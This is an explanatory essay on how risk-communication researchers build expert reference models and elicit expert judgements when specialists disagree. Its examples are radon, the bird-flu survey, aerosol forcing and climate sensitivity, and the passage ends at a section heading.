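# Building an expert reference model when the experts disagree

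## What a reference model is for, and how disagreement undermines it

Risk communication is the exchange of information that helps people decide about a possible harm. Researchers in the field often compare what the public believes about a hazard with what specialists know about it, and they need a baseline for the comparison. They usually build one by reading the scientific literature and questioning experts, then draw the result as a diagram of causes and effects. This diagram is the reference model, which many authors call the expert model. Where a lay belief differs from it, researchers record a gap or an error.

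Specialists on household radon, a radioactive gas, largely agree about how the hazard works, so one diagram can represent their views. Specialists on climate change, underground storage of carbon dioxide, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and advanced AI disagree about more things, sometimes including the diagram itself. A researcher in these fields then has several candidates for the baseline and no obvious justification for choosing one.

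Radon also shows why a diagram can be worth making even though a ranking of risks takes less work. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less worried about indoor air pollution. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom (1997) starts from this contrast and asks what causes it. The rankings alone don't show the cause. Two people may both rank radon low but need to learn different things, one because she has never heard of it (in Georgia, 39 per cent of people had not) and the other because he thinks it comes only from uranium mines.

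### The mental-models approach

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person already has about how something works and uses to interpret anything new. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models approach to risk communication around 1990, and four of them, including Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, wrote its handbook, *Risk Communication* (2002). Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's guide, *Assessing what to address in science communication* (2013), sets out the approach in four steps.

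Researchers first work out what people need to know to make a particular decision and draw it as a diagram, called the expert model. They leave out whatever has no bearing on that decision, such as the many things a radon specialist knows that don't affect whether a householder should test the basement. Granger Morgan and colleagues explain in the chapter *Mental Models Interviews* that the diagram must be largely complete before anyone designs an interview, because it determines which topics the interviewers will cover.

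The second step is to interview lay people. Interviewers start with the broadest question they can, to avoid planting ideas, and ask more specific questions only once the person has nothing more to add. When Bostrom and others studied climate change in the early 1990s, they began with little more than "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide but hardly ever about energy use, a confusion that a more specific opening question could have hidden. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to reveal the most common beliefs. Researchers then survey a larger sample to measure how common those beliefs are.

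In the third step, researchers compare the two models and write a message that addresses the differences. In the fourth, they test the message, ideally in a randomised trial. Atman, Bostrom and colleagues applied this method to radon in two 1994 papers. *Designing Risk Communications* sets out how to choose and organise a brochure's content. *Evaluating Risk Communications* compares three radon brochures by having people think aloud as they read, solve problems, and take a true-false test that let them express uncertainty. The approach can change behaviour as well as test scores. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that a DVD for adolescent girls, designed from such interviews, increased abstinence and condom use and reduced sexually transmitted infections six months later.

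Interviews with non-experts can also correct the expert model. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) describe a study in Kenya, where farmers had rejected a chemical dip for poultry carcasses. The food-safety experts did not know that shoppers avoided dipped carcasses because they feared the chemicals. When interviews reveal such a factor, Morgan and Fischhoff would add it to the expert model and, if necessary, bring in a scientist who understands it.

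### A small influence diagram for radon

The expert model is usually an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are factors and decisions and whose arrows show which factors bear on which others. Decision analysts devised these diagrams to summarise choices under uncertainty. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff define an arrow as running from one factor to another when knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. For example, knowing a patient's age should change one's prediction of severe COVID-19. Most arrows in a risk diagram represent causal links, though the definition does not require this.

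Radon forms in the ground as uranium decays, seeps into houses with the air in the soil, and over years of exposure raises the occupants' risk of lung cancer. A minimal diagram has seven factors and two decisions:

- radon in the soil, openings in the foundation, *decision to fit a ventilation system* → radon in the indoor air
- radon in the indoor air, hours spent at home → radiation dose to the lungs
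- radiation dose to the lungs, smoking → lung cancer
- *decision to test the air* → *decision to fit a ventilation system*

The last arrow represents information, because a householder who has tested knows whether a ventilation system is worth paying for. The diagram that researchers used in practice was more detailed and described a house with a crawl space under the floor. According to a caption in *Risk Analysis and Human Behavior*, it served both as a standard for lay mental models and as a scheme for organising what those models contained.

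An influence diagram can also include a table of probabilities for each factor with arrows running into it. For instance, the table P(lung cancer | dose, smoking) gives the chance of lung cancer at each combination of dose and smoking habit. Once all the tables are filled in, one can compute the chance of cancer with and without the ventilation system. Coding an interview requires only the nodes, the arrows, and the direction of each effect.

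Two coders read each transcript independently and judge which of the diagram's concepts the person covered. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom regard 70 per cent agreement between coders as fairly good for a complicated scheme. Experts also read the transcripts and mark possible misunderstandings. With the small diagram above, the coding of some invented remarks would look like this:

| What the householder says | Part of the diagram | Code |
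|---|---|---|
| "It comes up out of the ground, through the cracks." | soil and openings → indoor air | correct |
| "That's from uranium mines. We don't have any." | soil → indoor air | mistaken |
| "Once it's in the house you never get rid of it." | ventilation system → indoor air | mistaken |
| Nothing about smoking, even when prompted | smoking → lung cancer | missing |
| "If I test, I'll have to tell whoever buys the house." | none | new code |

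People do make both mistakes. Bostrom reports that some people blame industrial or mining waste for most exposure, when the main source for most people is gas from the soil under the house. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that people thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic waste at a dump, and did not realise how easily a homeowner can fix the problem. Radon actually decays within days, so the level drops once less of it gets in.

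Even with an agreed diagram, the coder sometimes hesitates because, as Bostrom warns, misconceptions and disagreements can be hard to tell apart. Her example is people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under power lines. Very strong fields do produce physical sensations, so the claim could reflect a disagreement about circumstances. But people almost never encounter fields that strong in daily life, so she concludes that the belief is probably a misconception. She can judge this because specialists agree about the strengths involved.

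### What goes wrong when the experts differ

An expert model is a composite. Granger Morgan and colleagues note in the chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* that no single expert need know everything in it. This is harmless for radon, because a geologist knows about the soil, a building engineer about foundations and an epidemiologist about lungs, and their contributions fit together. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff likewise write that the influence diagram "pools and synthesizes" the relevant science.

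That kind of pooling assumes that the experts supply different pieces. If two of them give incompatible accounts of the same piece, somebody has to choose one, average them or leave the piece out, and a reader of the finished diagram cannot tell which was done.

Disagreement between experts first causes problems in scoring. Suppose a survey includes the statement "A lifetime in a house at the level where the EPA advises action adds more than one chance in a hundred of lung cancer." Respondents mark it true or false and say how sure they are, from 50 per cent (guessing) to 100 per cent (certain). One householder marks it true and is 90 per cent sure. Expert A puts the added risk at 2 in 100, and expert B puts it at 0.5 in 100. Under A's model the householder knows the fact and needs no help, but under B's she holds a false belief with high confidence. That is one of the two conditions that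 Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom single out for intervention (the other is a true belief held with little confidence). Averaging the experts' figures does not solve the problem. The ordinary mean is 1.25 in 100, so her answer is correct. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is exactly 1 in 100, so her answer is wrong because the statement says "more than". Her grade therefore depends on which average is used, and neither expert gave either figure.

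The disagreement also affects the later steps. A brochure that corrects her using B's figure would teach what A considers an error, and the domain experts who have to approve the brochure's accuracy are the same people who disagree.

There is little practical guidance on building a reference model when experts disagree. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe the expert step only briefly, as a literature review plus a panel, because scientists tend to know how to run both. They give more detail on the interviews and surveys, in which few scientists have training. They don't explain what to do when the panel fails to agree. The handbook by Granger Morgan and colleagues has no chapter or section heading on expert disagreement, though in the preface they ask readers to treat the book as a field guide rather than a cookbook, and to innovate where the standard methods fall short. Mayer and Bruine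 de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapt the approach to public decisions about emerging technologies, where one would expect panels to split most often, and offer strategies for four challenges that practitioners may face.

### Numerical, structural and value disagreement

A researcher's options for handling a disagreement depend on where in the diagram it lies. In numerical disagreement, experts accept the same nodes and arrows but fill in the probability tables differently. In structural disagreement, they draw different nodes or arrows. In value disagreement, they differ over which outcomes are bad, how bad they are, or who should decide.

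Experts A and B above disagree numerically. A test of radiation models after the Chernobyl accident shows how easily such differences arise even when everyone starts from the same evidence. Hoffman and Thiessen gave thirteen European research groups identical data on the fallout, the local diet and the contamination of food, and asked each group to estimate how much radioactive caesium had ended up in people's bodies. Burgman, Layman and French (2021), in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, compare two of the groups' estimates with the actual amounts at a site in central Bohemia. One group's estimate was close to the average for 1987 and nearly perfect for 1989. The other group's estimate was too high for 1987 because it overestimated the caesium in people's diets. This was an error about the amount, since both groups agreed that food carried caesium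 into the body. Its estimate for 1989 was too low for a reason closer to structure. The group assumed that farmers would till the soil, which would have left less caesium for plants to take up, but the farmers did not till it.

Burgman and colleagues illustrate structural disagreement with a workshop on forest fires in Australia. The organisers divided people of varied experience into groups, and each group listed the factors that drive fires and drew its own diagram. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. The two diagrams shared some factors and arrows, but each had factors that the other lacked. Adjusting probabilities cannot reconcile them, because a factor missing from a diagram has no probability table there to adjust. The organisers also compiled a consensus diagram from the thirteen fire models produced, keeping the themes and links that occurred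 most often. The consensus diagram is a useful picture of what the participants had in common. But if lay beliefs were scored against it, somebody who named a cause that only one group of experts had drawn would score as if no expert had thought of it.

Experts can disagree about values even when they agree on every fact. Bostrom points out that experts who accept the same harms and probabilities may still rank risks differently if some look at the worst possible outcome and others at the expected loss. Suppose one hazard kills ten people every year and another has one chance in 10,000 each year of killing 50,000. The second has an expected toll of five deaths a year, so an expert who goes by expected loss considers the first twice as bad. An expert who goes by the worst case considers the second 5,000 times as bad. A member of the public who fears the second more is not making a factual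 mistake. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman concludes more generally that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of value.

Values still get into a reference model, mostly through the choice of where it ends. The radon diagram above stops at lung cancer and has no node for the worry a high reading causes or for the price of the house. Bostrom lists comparable omissions in professional risk assessment, such as counting deaths but ignoring illness, or overlooking stress. If the members of a panel all care about the same outcome, they may never notice that they have made a choice.

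In a live controversy, the three kinds of disagreement are usually hard to separate. Sandman describes the American experts who argued in 2017 over a Republican bill to replace Obamacare. Those most worried about poor people losing their insurance also thought the promised savings were hugely exaggerated, while those most attracted by the savings thought far fewer people would lose insurance. A large reform could easily save a lot of money and leave many people uninsured, yet he found few experts who expected both. He draws on four decades of consulting on risk controversies rather than a systematic count, but a survey that Bostrom cites is consistent with his account. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and that scientists in universities saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants.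 Panels drawn from different groups could each agree easily on a diagram and still produce different diagrams.

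## Choosing the experts and questioning them one at a time

Panels from different backgrounds may draw different diagrams, so a researcher can begin by recording each specialist's beliefs before anyone tries to reconcile them. Decision analysts call this expert elicitation. An interviewer asks each expert for carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, often as a subjective probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks the different possible values are. Granger Morgan, who co-wrote the mental-models handbook, has worked on such interviews since the 1970s. In 2009 he and seven co-authors described the method in CCSP 5.2, a report for the US government's Climate Change Science Program.

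In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan recalls that an editor at the journal PNAS told him it was getting too many questionable elicitation papers and asked him for a commentary. In the resulting article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he warns that elicitation is not a cheap or easy substitute for research. He would use it only when a decision cannot wait and the best available research still leaves too much unknown.

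### Who belongs on the panel

Morgan argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that an elicitation should capture the range of responsible judgement in a field, rather than match the proportions of a population as a poll does, so the researcher recruits people from every major school of thought. According to the CCSP report, one expert with an unusual view may have the physics right while all the others have it wrong, so counting experts can't show which view is correct. If eight of ten interviewees agree, that may only reflect whom the researcher invited.

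Somebody still has to decide which views are responsible. Morgan's team has relied on its own judgement and its reading of the literature, though he mentions that more formal methods exist. Reputation is a poor guide to performance. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed with each other, but their rankings did not predict the actual scores. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, consider credentials and peer recommendations poor guides too. They advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender, in the hope that they will also think differently.

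Hanea and her co-authors report that current guidance favours panels of four to ten experts. With fewer than five, one outlier can distort the average, and beyond twelve, each additional expert adds very little. But those limits come mainly from studies that averaged the experts' judgements. A researcher who wants to map the range of views, and who follows Morgan in not averaging them, has a reason to keep interviewing until no new positions emerge. Morgan and two colleagues interviewed 24 specialists for a study of aerosols, the airborne particles that affect climate.

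A survey from October 2005 shows how much the choice of panel can matter. Many people then feared that the H5N1 bird-flu virus would cause a pandemic, and the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant convened a meeting of public health and technology specialists. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical and 17 non-medical experts at the meeting. They first asked for the probability that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. To avoid ambiguity, they defined efficient spread as spread through at least two generations of human cases.

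The medical experts' median answer was about 15 per cent, and the non-medical experts gave much higher figures. The medical experts saw almost no chance that effective vaccines and antiviral drugs would be available. The non-medical experts thought this much more likely, so greater pessimism does not explain their higher figures. Both groups expected similarly heavy casualties if the virus started to spread.

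Fischhoff offers two explanations in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. The technology specialists may have heard both the calmer and the more worried doctors and sided with the worried ones. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how concerned the doctors were and inferred a high probability of efficient spread. But the doctors expected the disease to kill about 15 per cent of those who caught it, so even a 10 per cent chance was enough to alarm them.

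No such pandemic followed, but this is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. An expert who had said 10 per cent gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and one who had said 70 per cent gave it 0.3, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by only three to one. At the time, a researcher comparing the public with "the experts" would have got different results depending on whether the experts were doctors or technologists. A lay person who put the chance at one in two would have looked badly mistaken compared with the doctors, but much less so compared with the technologists.

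One remedy is to decide who counts as an expert separately for each question. Fischhoff calls the technology specialists an exceptionally smart lay audience on this question, since they had come to advise on keeping society running. The questionnaire can also help by letting people decline to answer. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, reports that participants complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but had no option for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise".

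The remedy fails when a question belongs to several disciplines. The economist William Nordhaus found in 1994 that natural and social scientists disagreed systematically about how much damage climate change would do, though both groups had relevant expertise.

### Numbers, cards and a junior colleague

Morgan insists on numerical answers because a word such as "likely" can hide a disagreement. He tested this on the executive committee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board. The agency had proposed to describe chemicals as "likely" or "not likely" to cause cancer in people, and he asked the members what probabilities the two terms meant to them. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. The highest that counted as "not likely" differed by a factor of more than 100,000. Some probabilities were "likely" to one member and "not likely" to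 another.

The problem looks smaller in Mosteller and Youtz's review of twenty studies, which found that the average meaning of most such expressions varied only modestly. "Likely" averaged about 0.69 and "unlikely" about 0.16. They thought a standard code might be possible. Psychologists who commented on the paper objected that meaning depends too much on context, and the EPA result supports them. A researcher also learns little from a steady average about what one particular expert means. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis, asked colleagues who had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

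Some organisations now define words such as "likely" with numbers. In a 2021 European Food Safety Authority assessment, *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, "likely" meant a probability of 66 to 90 per cent. The experts had nearly five weeks to answer 52 questions on this scale in private. Without such a scale, experts whose estimates differ a thousandfold could all approve a reference model in which some harm is "unlikely".

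Another reason Morgan interviews experts privately is that, according to the CCSP report, people in face-to-face groups avoid conflict, and one or two members dominate without knowing more than the rest. The group then converges and becomes even more overconfident. His team visits experts one at a time, typically in their own offices, where the experts can consult their papers and occasionally ask a colleague to run an analysis. The team usually publishes the participants' names but does not link them to particular answers, to reduce peer pressure, especially over extreme estimates. The experts still know that their peers may ask them to defend their answers, and the CCSP report suggests that this discourages bias. Experts may discuss the evidence together beforehand, and many studies let them revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

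Before the visits, the researchers work with the experts to prepare a set of cards, each naming a factor that may influence the quantity. An expert can use blank cards to add, change or combine factors. The expert then sorts the cards twice, first by how strongly each factor influences the quantity and then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ. For example, the length of a route strongly affects how long the drive takes, but it adds no uncertainty if the driver knows the route is 30 miles. Traffic might rank second for influence but first for uncertainty. The second order helps the expert concentrate on the factors that should make the distribution wide.

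The cards also help show what kind of disagreement the experts have. Two experts who keep the same cards but later give different probabilities may disagree only about the numbers. If one of them writes a new factor on a blank card and the other considers it irrelevant, their disagreement is structural. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a seven-step guide, recommends elicitation for questions about a model's boundaries and structure as well as its numbers. According to the CCSP report, learning how experts think the variables are related is often more important than getting a distribution for each one, but most studies had paid less attention to it.

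Morgan usually brings a postdoctoral researcher or other junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature systematically and has no reputation in the field to protect. When an answer seems to conflict with a group's published results, the colleague mentions them. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the results and changes the answer. More often the expert knows them but discounts them, for instance because they doubt how the group calibrated its instrument. The interviewer then has the expert's reason for disagreeing as well as a number, and can raise the same objection with the next expert.

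The cards and the junior colleague counteract availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues demonstrated it in 1978 by asking well-educated Americans how many people died each year from various causes. The respondents underestimated deaths from stroke, which rarely make the news, and overestimated deaths from botulism, which nearly always do. An expert can make the same kind of mistake by recalling a vivid recent paper and forgetting several dull ones.

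### A drive to the airport

Morgan teaches the numerical part of the interview through an example in which he questions an imaginary colleague about the drive to the airport, which the colleague has often made at midday. The result should be a cumulative distribution, a curve showing for each number of minutes the probability that the drive takes no longer than that. Morgan first makes the question precise by separating the drive from the walks to the car and the gate, and by specifying normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades. The CCSP report estimates that differences in how experts understand a question can add as much uncertainty as the choice of elicitation technique, or more.

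Morgan then asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague says it once took 60 and he missed his flight. When pressed further, he concedes that 65 is possible in normal traffic and raises his maximum. For the minimum, he reasons that the airport is 30 miles away and everyone drives at 60 miles an hour, so the drive takes 30 minutes. Since he sometimes goes a bit faster, he settles on 25 to 30. Morgan asks about values in between only after he has both the maximum and the minimum.

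| Question, in the order asked | Answer | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible drive? | 45 minutes, raised to 65 | P(65 minutes or less) = 1 |
| Shortest possible drive? | 25 to 30 minutes | P(25 minutes or less) = 0 |
| Probability of less than 60 minutes? | 0.98 | P(60 minutes or less) = 0.98 |
| Probability of more than 40 minutes? | 0.65 | P(40 minutes or less) = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 |

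The answers obey the rules of probability. The curve never falls between 25 and 65 minutes, passing through 0, 0.35, 0.98 and 1, and the three intervals between those values have probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02, which add up to 1. If the colleague had also given a probability of 0.5 for less than 40 minutes, his two answers about 40 minutes would have added up to 1.15, and he would have had to change one of them. The CCSP report recommends building some redundancy into the questions to expose such conflicts.

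Answers can obey the rules and still conflict with one another. If straight lines join the four points, the probability of a drive of 45 minutes or less is 0.35 + (5/20 × 0.63), or about 0.51. The colleague's later answers therefore imply a nearly even chance of a drive longer than 45 minutes, which he first called the maximum. They also imply a 65 per cent chance of an average speed below 45 miles an hour (30 miles in 40 minutes), although he has just said that everyone drives at 60. He may lose ten minutes at traffic lights, or his 0.65 may be too high. The straight lines are an assumption, so the interviewer should ask him directly about 45 minutes and remind him of his earlier answers.

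Morgan asks for the best estimate last because of anchoring. People who start from one number and adjust it usually don't adjust far enough, even when the number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A colleague who began with "about 35 minutes" might likewise have put his extremes only a few minutes either side of it.

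The main problem the interview has to overcome is that experts tend to give distributions that are too narrow. Psychologists measure this by asking for distributions of quantities with known values, such as the distance between two places. The surprise index is how often the true value falls below the expert's 1 per cent point or above the 99 per cent point. On the airport curve, a drive of less than about 25.4 minutes or more than 62.5 minutes would count as a surprise. The index should be 2 per cent for people who judge their uncertainty correctly, but in 21 studies with over 10,000 questions it ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. The middle half of each distribution, which should contain the true value half the time, typically contained it only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

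Most of those results come from laboratory tasks, but scientists make the same mistake in their own fields. Henrion and Fischhoff examined the recommended values for the speed of light and their error bars, which are supposed to cover every source of uncertainty. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bars did not include today's value. They extended only one standard deviation in each direction, so one miss would mean little, but the misses persisted for decades and also occurred with other physical constants.

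Interviewers routinely warn experts about overconfidence, but this has little if any effect, according to the research reviewed in the CCSP report. The report considers it more promising to ask how the true value could be well beyond the expert's limit, as Morgan did when he asked whether the drive had ever taken longer than 45 minutes. If the expert can explain how that could happen, the interviewer suggests widening the range.

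### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

Careful questioning does not help if nobody can predict the quantity. Morgan's first condition for an elicitation is therefore that some people have predictive expertise on the topic, which extensive knowledge of a subject does not guarantee. He is most confident that such expertise exists for questions of fact that depend largely on empirical science and well-validated models. He doubts it more as the outcome depends more on how individuals and societies behave.

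Two findings about forecasters that Fischhoff cites fit this view. Murphy and Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained 70 per cent of the time. Philip Tetlock questioned foreign policy experts for many years and found them generally overconfident. Weather forecasters also learn within a day whether they were right, so the comparison is not a clean test of Morgan's condition. The Chernobyl modellers who misjudged what farmers would do made the kind of error Morgan would expect.

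Morgan treats the condition as a matter of degree. His own elicitations include the cost of small nuclear reactors, which depends on companies and regulators as well as on engineering. The bird-flu survey also mixed a question mostly about biology, whether the virus would adapt to people, with one that depended on governments and manufacturers, whether enough vaccine would exist in time. By Morgan's standard, the doctors' estimate of 15 per cent for efficient spread deserved more trust than their near-zero estimate for vaccines.

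Morgan and the physicist David Keith recommend bounding analysis for future energy use, which depends heavily on behaviour. The analyst lists every development that could make energy use very high, does the same for very low use, and then has critics repeatedly challenge both lists. Morgan prefers this to writing a few detailed scenarios because each added detail makes a story seem more probable and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. The lists would also be useful for a reference model, because an expert who cannot say how probable an outcome is may still know what could cause it.

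### Evidence for the individual steps

Researchers have documented the biases much better than the remedies. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a project that combined reviews with controlled experiments, found little empirical support for almost any choice of method. It still recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and asking about quantities they might observe directly. Hanea and colleagues add that nobody has properly measured how interviewers influence the results or whether training experts improves their judgements. They suggest a limit of about twenty questions a day, based on practical experience.

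Even asking for extremes first has been tested less than its popularity suggests, and specialists disagree about how widely to use it. Upper and lower limits have a clear meaning for a quantity such as driving time, but not for the probability of a single event, such as a pandemic within three years. The CCSP report generally advises against asking experts how uncertain they are about their own probabilities, because there is no true probability for a range to contain. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for limits, to make experts consider how they might be wrong, but would use only the best estimate in the analysis. They acknowledge that this benefit is a sensible intuition that hasn't been tested enough.

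The review also compares three widely used protocols. Like Morgan's, all three begin with private, independent answers. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the experts get no feedback on one another's answers. In SHELF, they discuss their answers and agree on a single distribution for the group. In IDEA, they discuss their answers and then each give a second private estimate. Data from IDEA studies suggest that experts change their minds only when they hear good reasons, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgement. Experts who never talk to one another may therefore repeat errors that a colleague could have corrected. IDEA has an advantage over SHELF in a divided field because its second round yields a separate answer from each expert, so a researcher can see which disagreements remain after the discussion.

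## Climate sensitivity: one distribution for each expert

Starting in the mid-1990s, Granger Morgan and his colleagues conducted these private interviews with climate scientists and printed each expert's distribution beside the others without averaging them. Their best-known subject is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, so nobody has measured the true value. But researchers have kept estimating it, so we can compare what experts believed in 1995 and 2010 with what later evidence supported.

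### Sixteen experts in 1995

For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists. According to Morgan, they asked how much the global average temperature would have changed 200 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Specifying 200 years helped because the oceans take centuries to warm, so an expert with 50 years in mind would have given a lower figure.

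The resulting chart has a row for each expert. A line spans all the values the expert considered possible. Tick marks on the line enclose 95 per cent of the expert's probability, and a box encloses the middle half. An open dot marks the best estimate, and a filled dot marks the mean. If the filled dot is well to the right of the open one, the expert gave some probability to warming far above the best estimate.

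CCSP (2008), the public draft of the report for the Climate Change Science Program, reprints this chart next to one from the same interviews on the temperature gradient between the poles and the equator. All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity, but the experts disagreed much more about the gradient, although the two quantities are closely related. The draft mentions that scientists had discussed sensitivity widely, so the experts may have agreed partly because they had read the same published ranges. The interviews cannot show how much this contributed. A researcher who asked only about sensitivity would have thought the panel nearly unanimous about warming, and would not have known that the experts' answers gave no firm baseline for judging lay beliefs about the Arctic.

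The one dissenter expected far less warming than the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that fifteen experts had said 3 °C and one had said 0.5 °C. The mean would be 2.84 °C, and a reader could not tell from the mean alone that fifteen experts agreed and one did not.

An average can mislead even more when experts disagree about the direction of a change. Morgan, Louis Pitelka and Elena Shevliakova (2001) asked forest ecologists how a climate with doubled carbon dioxide would affect the amount of living matter in forests and the carbon in forest soils. The ecologists disagreed about whether several of these quantities would grow or shrink. If one expert expects a gain of 20 per cent and another a loss of 20 per cent, the average is no change, which neither expects. A lay person who expected no change would match that average.

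### Aerosols, and a comparison with the official range

Aerosols, many of them from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and alter clouds. On balance they cool the planet and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Scientists express such influences as forcing, the change they cause in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Negative values mean cooling.

Anyone who wants to work out climate sensitivity from the warming so far needs to know the aerosol forcing. The simplest method uses an energy balance that Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, set out. Let F be the total forcing since pre-industrial times, T the warming since then, and N the energy imbalance that remains because the oceans are still taking up heat. The warming has so far offset F − N, so each degree offsets (F − N)/T. If a doubling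 of carbon dioxide adds a forcing F₂, the warming needed to offset it is

S = F₂ × T / (F − N).

Marvel and Webb give central values of 4.0 W/m² for F₂, 1.03 °C for T, 0.6 W/m² for N and 1.83 W/m² for F. Changing only the aerosol part of F gives these results:

| Aerosol cooling | Total forcing F | Implied sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 W/m² weaker than the central value | 2.33 W/m² | 2.4 °C |
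| Central value | 1.83 W/m² | 3.3 °C |
| 0.5 W/m² stronger than the central value | 1.33 W/m² | 5.6 °C |

An error in the aerosol figure can raise the estimate of climate sensitivity much more than an equal error in the other direction can lower it. If aerosols have offset a lot of warming, sensitivity could be very high.

Morgan, Peter Adams and Keith questioned 24 aerosol specialists in 2005 and published the results in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Aerosol Forcing* (2006). The CCSP draft puts their 24 distributions on the same scale as the ranges from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that periodically reviews climate research and publishes a summary agreed by its authors. The experts' ranges and the IPCC's 2007 range were all 90 per cent intervals. Thirteen of the 24 experts set their lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven set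 their upper limit above it. The draft takes this as a sign that the IPCC range may have been overconfident.

The counts alone are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the IPCC had used the median of the experts' lower limits and the median of their upper limits, about 12 of the 24 would have gone beyond its range at each end. Thirteen went beyond it at the strong-cooling end, which is close to that number, and seven at the other end, which is well short of it. The typical specialist therefore allowed for stronger cooling than the IPCC did, but was not more uncertain in both directions. More than half the panel thought there was over a 5 per cent chance of aerosol cooling beyond the IPCC's limit, and if cooling is that strong, climate sensitivity is high. An official range that leaves out this possibility is a poor baseline for judging whether a member of the public is worrying too much.

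A consensus range might be narrower for a good reason, that a team of authors reviews more evidence than any one of them has read, or because of group pressure, which private interviews avoid. Morgan thinks IPCC judgements are often tighter than those of individual investigators, and has advised the IPCC to question its authors separately before they start on a joint position. Anyone could then see how far the range shrank during the discussion. Keith and the glaciologist Shawn Marshall saw even greater signs of overconfidence in the IPCC's sea-level estimates, although the CCSP draft's source for this was a private message about the first eight interviews of an unfinished study.

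### Fourteen experts and three futures in 2010

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) carried out the most detailed of the climate studies, *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*. They interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face and gave them three scenarios in which forcing stabilised at different levels. Because the scenarios fixed the forcing, the experts didn't have to predict how much carbon dioxide people would emit. This fits Morgan's condition about predictive expertise, since climate scientists have no special insight into what future governments will do.

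Even so, experts with the same training, looking at the same scenario, gave very different answers. For a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. Some of the interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of each expert's probability, did not overlap. Suppose one expert's interquartile range is 0.6 to 1.0 °C and another's is 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The first would give warming above 1.2 °C less than a 25 per cent chance, and the second would give it more than 75 per cent.

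Zickfeld and colleagues also asked about climate sensitivity. At the time, the IPCC gave 4.5 °C as the top of its "likely" range, and "likely" meant a probability of about two in three. If the remaining third is split equally above and below the range, the IPCC's implied probability of a sensitivity over 4.5 °C was about 0.17. Ten of the 14 experts gave a higher probability. The equal split is the researchers' own assumption, but any reader would need a similar one to get a number from the IPCC summary.

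All 14 experts ranked the response of clouds as the largest contributor to their uncertainty about future temperature in every scenario. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and a warmer world could shift the balance either way. The experts disagreed about how much the other physical processes contributed. Most expected the next 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

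The experts also nearly agreed on one of the more alarming questions. Thirteen of the 14 put the chance of a "basic state change" in the climate at 50 per cent or more if forcing levelled off at 7 W/m² in 2200, equal to about one and three-quarter doublings of carbon dioxide. This included changes that had become inevitable but had not yet happened. The phrase is broad, and it is easier to agree that something fundamental will change than to agree on what. Still, the experts were closer on this question than the spread for 2050 would suggest.

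### From fourteen rows to one sentence

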